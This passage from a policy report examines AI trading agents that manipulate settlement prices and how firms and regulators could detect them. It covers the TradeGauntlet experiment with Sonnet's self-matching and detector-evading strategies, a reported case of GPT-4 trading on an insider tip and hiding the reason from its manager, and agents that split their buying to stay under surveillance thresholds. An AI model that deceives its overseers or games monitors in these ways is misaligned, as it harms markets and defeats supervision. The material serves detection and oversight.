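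The gates removed all of these alerts because they rejected any order that would trade with the model's own. Size limits can have the same effect. If a gate caps waiting orders at twice the usual quantity on offer and the detector looks for three times that quantity, the detector will never raise an alert. A firm with no alerts may therefore have learned nothing about its agent. The rejected orders are more informative because they show that Sonnet tried to trade with itself 16 times behind the gate.

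The gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the amount it both bought and sold as a market maker, by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many different prices it could quote and only nine broke the cap on total size, so relaxing the limit on prices might recover much of the lost trading.

A one-sentence reminder about conduct had different effects on the two models. Without a gate, it reduced the number of Sonnet sessions with self-matches from 10 in 30 to two, with no detectable loss of business. Haiku traded less after the same reminder, and its alerts, already very few, did not detectably fall. A firm that relies on written instructions would need to test them again whenever it changes the model.

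A search program also found trading strategies that evaded the detector's rules. A second detector, trained on examples, caught those strategies but wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker. Tighter gates also hurt honest traders. When Nandi and colleagues halved the cap on total size, the change shut two of their honest market-making programs out of the market almost entirely.

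*TradeGauntlet* did not test benchmark manipulation. Neither model held a contract tied to a benchmark, and the simulator had one traded instrument and no closing auction. Sonnet refused in all 240 attempts to design orders that would evade surveillance. But that request was openly improper, and a firm would more likely ask its agent to raise profits and let it choose the method.

### Testing and records

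A firm could adapt part of the *TradeGauntlet* method to settlement prices. Nandi and colleagues ran the same sessions with prices that responded to waiting orders and with prices that didn't, then compared the trader's final wealth in the two cases. The difference measures how much the trader gained from its effect on prices. Some honest market makers gained too, so a firm couldn't identify a manipulator from the difference alone.

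For a learning agent, comparing what two copies learn would be more informative. The firm trains one copy in a simulator where its orders move the settlement price, and the other in a simulator where they don't. An agent with a real hedge to close has a reason to trade in the window in both simulators. If only the first copy buys in the window, it is probably buying to move the price. The firm can then reverse the direction of its contracts and retrain the first copy. If the retrained copy sells in the window even though its hedging task is the same, the evidence is much stronger. The firm should repeat the test after each retraining and with several assumptions about price impact, because a simulator that understates impact could hide the problem.

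Investigators will later need to reconstruct what the agent did. *TradeGauntlet* saves every attempted order and every reply from the language model so that it can replay a session exactly. It needs the saved replies because the model may answer the same question differently the second time. For a benchmark case, the firm should also record its exposure at the time of each order, the version of the agent, the agent's reward and the reason for choosing that version. It should keep rejected orders too, because repeated attempts to exceed a limit at every settlement may show what the agent has learned.

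Borjigin and He suggest that a firm could give its regulator a cryptographic proof that its agent obeyed every limit, without revealing the trades. They only simulated this step in their experiment. Such a proof would show that the agent kept its trading below 10% of volume, but an agent can manipulate a thin market without exceeding that limit.

### What the rules already require

The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to stock markets to check orders before sending them and block any that exceed credit limits or are clearly mistaken. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the next year, in its first case under the rule.

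A modest push near the close would probably pass these checks, because each order is affordable and sensibly priced. Nandi and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't prescribe caps on total waiting orders like those in *TradeGauntlet*. The rule also doesn't cover corn futures. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated futures trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

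FINRA requires US brokers to supervise their business, and it confirmed in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI. Its 2015 guidance on algorithmic trading suggests that people other than a program's developers test the program. This is good advice for a learned strategy, because a developer whose bonus depends on the agent's profits has little reason to ask how the agent makes them. Brokers don't have to follow the suggestion, but one that ignores it may find it harder to defend itself against a charge of failing to supervise.

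The European Union's RTS 6 rules require investment firms that use trading algorithms to test each algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, keep the test environment separate from live trading, and limit the price and size of orders. Firms must also have a kill switch, staff who monitor trading in real time, and an automated surveillance system that checks for manipulation and can replay past orders.

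It is less clear how the testing requirement applies to an agent that keeps learning. Its behavior near the close can change overnight without anyone editing the code, so a firm that counts only new code as a substantial update might never test it again. RTS 6 also doesn't specify what an agent's reward should include, or require firms' order checks to account for benchmark exposure. A firm could install every control on the list and still reward its agent for each dollar its contracts gain from a higher settlement price.

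## How should surveillance across firms and markets be organised?

A firm that rewards its agent for moving a settlement price is unlikely to report itself, so someone outside the firm has to detect the manipulation. Most outsiders can see either the trades that move the price or the positions that profit from it, but not both.

Suppose a trading firm holds $100 million of cash-settled futures on an index of 30 small US companies. The futures settle on the shares' prices in the stock exchange's closing auction, so a 0.1% rise in the index earns the firm $100,000. The firm's trading agent buys $10 million of the shares in the auction through a different broker, which lifts the index by 0.1%. If prices fall back the next morning, the firm loses about $10,000 on the shares but still makes about $90,000 overall.

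| Who | What they see of the share purchases | What they see of the futures |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Everything | Everything |
| Broker for the shares | Everything | Nothing |
| Broker for the futures | Nothing | Everything |
| Stock exchange | Orders, usually under the broker's name | Nothing |
| Futures exchange | Nothing, unless it asks | Orders and large positions |
| Index administrator | Prices and volumes | Nothing |
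| SEC (securities regulator) | Orders, with a code for the customer | Nothing, unless it asks |
| CFTC (derivatives regulator) | Nothing, unless it asks | Large positions at the end of each day |

The agent looks like an index fund buying at the close to the share broker, and the firm looks like a customer with an ordinary position to the futures broker. The CFTC requires a futures exchange whose contract settles on another market's prices to have rules or agreements that give it access to its traders' activity in that market. But the exchange needs a reason to ask for this information, and neither the share purchases nor the futures position gives it one.

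### The gap between US reporting systems

The largest US system is the Consolidated Audit Trail. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, officials needed almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because each market kept its own records. The SEC then required exchanges and brokers to send every order, cancellation and trade in US shares and share options to one database. Each customer has the same code at every broker, so an SEC analyst could find a firm's purchases even if the firm had split them among several brokers.

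The database leaves out futures. For a VIX auction like the disputed one in April 2018, it would show the S&P 500 options a trader bought and any VIX options the trader held, but not the trader's VIX futures. An analyst could therefore misjudge whether the trader was hedging.

In February 2025 the SEC also stopped requiring brokers to report names, addresses and birth years for most individual customers, because a breach could expose millions of investors. An analyst can follow trades under a customer's code but may have to ask a broker who the customer is. The system costs roughly $200 million a year, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for who should pay.

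The CFTC relies on large-trader reports. Every day, brokers and clearing firms report each customer whose position in a futures market reaches a set level, such as 250 contracts for corn. By the CFTC's estimate, these reports usually cover 70% to 90% of the open positions in a market. They show the exposure that the SEC can't see, but only at the end of the day, so a position opened at noon and settled at one o'clock never appears in them. They also leave out a grain company's contracts with farmers, although a large trader must keep records of such deals and give them to the CFTC on request.

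The two agencies could match many of their records using the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies in financial markets. US law lets the CFTC share traders' positions with other agencies in confidence. However, the firm could hold the futures in one subsidiary and buy the shares through another with a different LEI. The public LEI database lists parent companies, but it relies on companies' own reports and wouldn't reveal cooperation between firms with no formal link.

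### Europe, India and public blockchains

In the European Union, investment firms report their trades in shares, bonds and exchange-traded derivatives to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. The reports identify the buyer and the seller by legal entity identifier (LEI) or a personal code, so the regulator can connect purchases of shares with trades in futures on those shares. The regulator still has to estimate a trader's exposure by adding up past trades. The reports also leave out spot currency trades, which set the 4 p.m. fix.

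An EU transaction report identifies the person or algorithm that decided on the trade. Firms choose their own identifiers and must give each distinct program or strategy a different one. This works well for a program that changes only when somebody edits it, but an agent that keeps learning could trade under one identifier for months while its strategy near the close changed completely, unless the firm issued a new identifier after each round of training.

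EU brokers and exchanges must also report orders that they reasonably suspect are manipulative, including orders that never traded. In the index example, neither broker would probably report anything, because each would see only normal business. The duty works better for spoofing, where the suspicious orders all arrive in one market.

India comes closest to a single system of surveillance across markets. SEBI regulates both shares and the options on them, and clients trade under codes linked to their tax numbers. SEBI could therefore compare Jane Street's share trades with its options, a kind of comparison that no single US agency can routinely make. The combined data did not settle whether the trades were manipulative, and Jane Street cites two official reviews that it says found no evidence of manipulation.

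Anyone can immediately see each wallet's bets on a public blockchain, but no regulator has such a view of futures trading. The wallets' owners are pseudonymous, though. For Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, Binance's customer records could show who bought Bitcoin just before settlement, if a regulator had the legal power to demand them or could get help from a foreign authority.

### What supervisors are building

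CFTC chairman Michael Selig said in October 2026 that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes sooner, according to Law360 (*FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*). Davis (2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications (*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*).

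Surveillance software is more likely to detect learned manipulation by monitoring exposures than by searching messages, because there may be none that are incriminating. But better software can't make up for missing data. A CFTC program that reads only futures records would miss the share purchases in the index example.

There is some evidence that language models make unreliable monitors. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents that use language models, describes an experiment called *ReguSim* in which language-model monitors relied partly on names that gave away each trader's role. When the experimenters removed the names, a combined score for catching violations and avoiding false alarms fell by 8 to 18 points. A simple detector trained on examples did better than the language models. Regulators would be safer using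 language models to gather and sort records than to decide who is manipulating a price.

The Bank of England has concentrated on market stability. On 11 November, it published *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026), a speech by Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that he said in a 2024 speech that such agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

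Collusion between agents at different firms would make manipulation harder to detect. Suppose an exchange examines any account that does more than 20% of the buying in a settlement window. Two agents at different firms, each with contracts that gain from a higher price, could each do 15% of the buying without triggering a check. Each firm would also profit from the other's purchases, even if the agents had never communicated.

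The Bank's other work deals with agents that act alike. Its tests focus on herding, in which many traders make the same trade at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, an April 2026 letter to Parliament, reports that the committee had asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. In November the committee examined how agents at different institutions might interact or respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Supervisors need data on many firms' positions to study either herding or manipulation, so the two efforts could share the cost of collecting it.

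### Agents that supervise agents

Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own software agents. Each trading firm would combine data from all its models to detect, for example, several agents spoofing together. The regulators' agents would receive anonymized, aggregated data from many firms and look for patterns that no single firm could see. Independent auditors would run further checks, and regulators could electronically send firms compulsory changes to their controls.

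Anonymized, aggregated data is poorly suited to detecting benchmark manipulation. If a firm's share broker reports only total purchases and its futures broker reports only total positions, nobody can tell that the same firm is behind both. Differential privacy, one of the privacy methods that Kurshan and colleagues suggest, adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any single participant. That suits a study of herding, but it hides the information about individual participants that a manipulation investigator needs.

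Their other suggestion, secure multiparty computation, is more useful here. It lets several organizations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. The stock exchange's brokers could enter each customer's purchases in the settlement window, and the futures clearing firms could enter each customer's exposure. The calculation would reveal only the customers whose purchases and exposure were both large and in the same direction. The brokers and clearing firms would still need to use the same identifier for each customer.

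Kurshan and colleagues don't test their design, though they illustrate it with a case of spoofing. A faulty electronic control update could also block legitimate hedges at every firm at once.

### What to record about an agent

Once a regulator has joined the trades to the position, it needs to find out why the agent traded. For a language-model agent, that includes its tool calls, the requests it sends to other software to fetch a price, look up a position or place an order. These records would help in the index example:

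| Record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the firm had tested the agent that traded |
| Instructions | Whether anyone mentioned the closing auction |
| Reward | Whether the agent scored more when the futures gained |
| Positions visible to the agent | Whether it could tell that a higher close would pay |
| Tool calls | Whether it checked the futures position just before buying |
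| Human approvals | Who allowed the purchase, and what they knew |

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer needs, including most of these but not the reward. Their survey covers language-model agents, many of which were not trained on trading results. Some were trained on investment returns, however, and for those the reward would be one of the most informative records.

The agent's own explanation is the easiest record to collect, but it is weak evidence. In an experiment described in the survey, GPT-4 acted as a trader, received an insider tip, usually traded on it and then usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is a good reason to check an agent's explanation against its tool calls. Running the agent again may not resolve the doubt either, because in another study the most advanced models repeated their decisions only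 50% to 96% of the time when given identical inputs.

Ren and colleagues consider five things necessary to reconstruct a decision: the inputs and their times, the stated reasoning, the link between each order and its purpose, the model version, and any human intervention. The studies they reviewed recorded at most three of the five. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so the exact counts are provisional.

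The survey also found no study that recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations or from agents inside one firm's system, so nobody knows how often agents at separate firms push the same price together. Reading the agents' reasoning might not reveal coordination, because in one pricing experiment the model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price.

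Current rules leave much of this to firms. US brokers must store electronic records so that any alteration leaves a trace, but Ren and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't specify whether an agent's instructions, memory and reasoning count as records. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but its high-risk list doesn't include algorithmic trading. Six months would be too short anyway. SEBI's July 2025 order against Jane Street covered trading that began 30 months earlier.

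Orders should also carry an identifier for the underlying language model. If thousands of small customers use agents built on the same model and those agents all buy at the close, no account or broker will look unusual. A regulator that could group orders by model would find the cause much sooner.

### How much data should authorities share?

Storage is a minor cost for slow agents. An agent that reads and writes 20 kilobytes a minute produces about 8 megabytes of logs in a trading day and 2 gigabytes in a year. A program that sends thousands of orders a second produces far more. In both cases, somebody has to read the records. It would make sense for firms to keep the full logs and for regulators to request them only when the trades and positions look suspicious when viewed together.

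Confidentiality is a harder problem. If rivals learned that a grain company had to sell 1,000 futures at the close, they could sell first and buy back from it at a lower price. Regulators themselves should therefore match positions to trades, without letting exchanges or brokers see each other's customer data.

Regulators could do much of this without building another enormous database. After each settlement, the regulator of the market that sets the price could send the contract's regulator a list of the ten largest net buyers and ten largest net sellers. The contract's regulator would check which of those traders held contracts that gained from the price move, and ask them about their hedges. For 500 settlements a day, the lists would have 10,000 entries in total, while the Consolidated Audit Trail can receive hundreds of billions of records on a busy day.

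Such a list would miss a trader who split purchases among many small accounts, and it would include plenty of honest hedgers. It would also miss private contracts, unless traders with large benchmark exposures had to report them. The reporting threshold could depend on trading volume in the settlement window, so that a grain company in a busy market wouldn't have to report every modest hedge.

When the two markets are in different countries, regulators can already request brokers' records and the names of account owners from one another under an IOSCO agreement signed by more than 120 authorities. But a regulator normally makes such a request after it suspects something, and one that sees only ordinary purchases at the close has no reason to do so. Exchanging short lists automatically would solve this for regulators that agreed to take part, though a trader could still move the position or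 the trades to a country whose regulator had not agreed.
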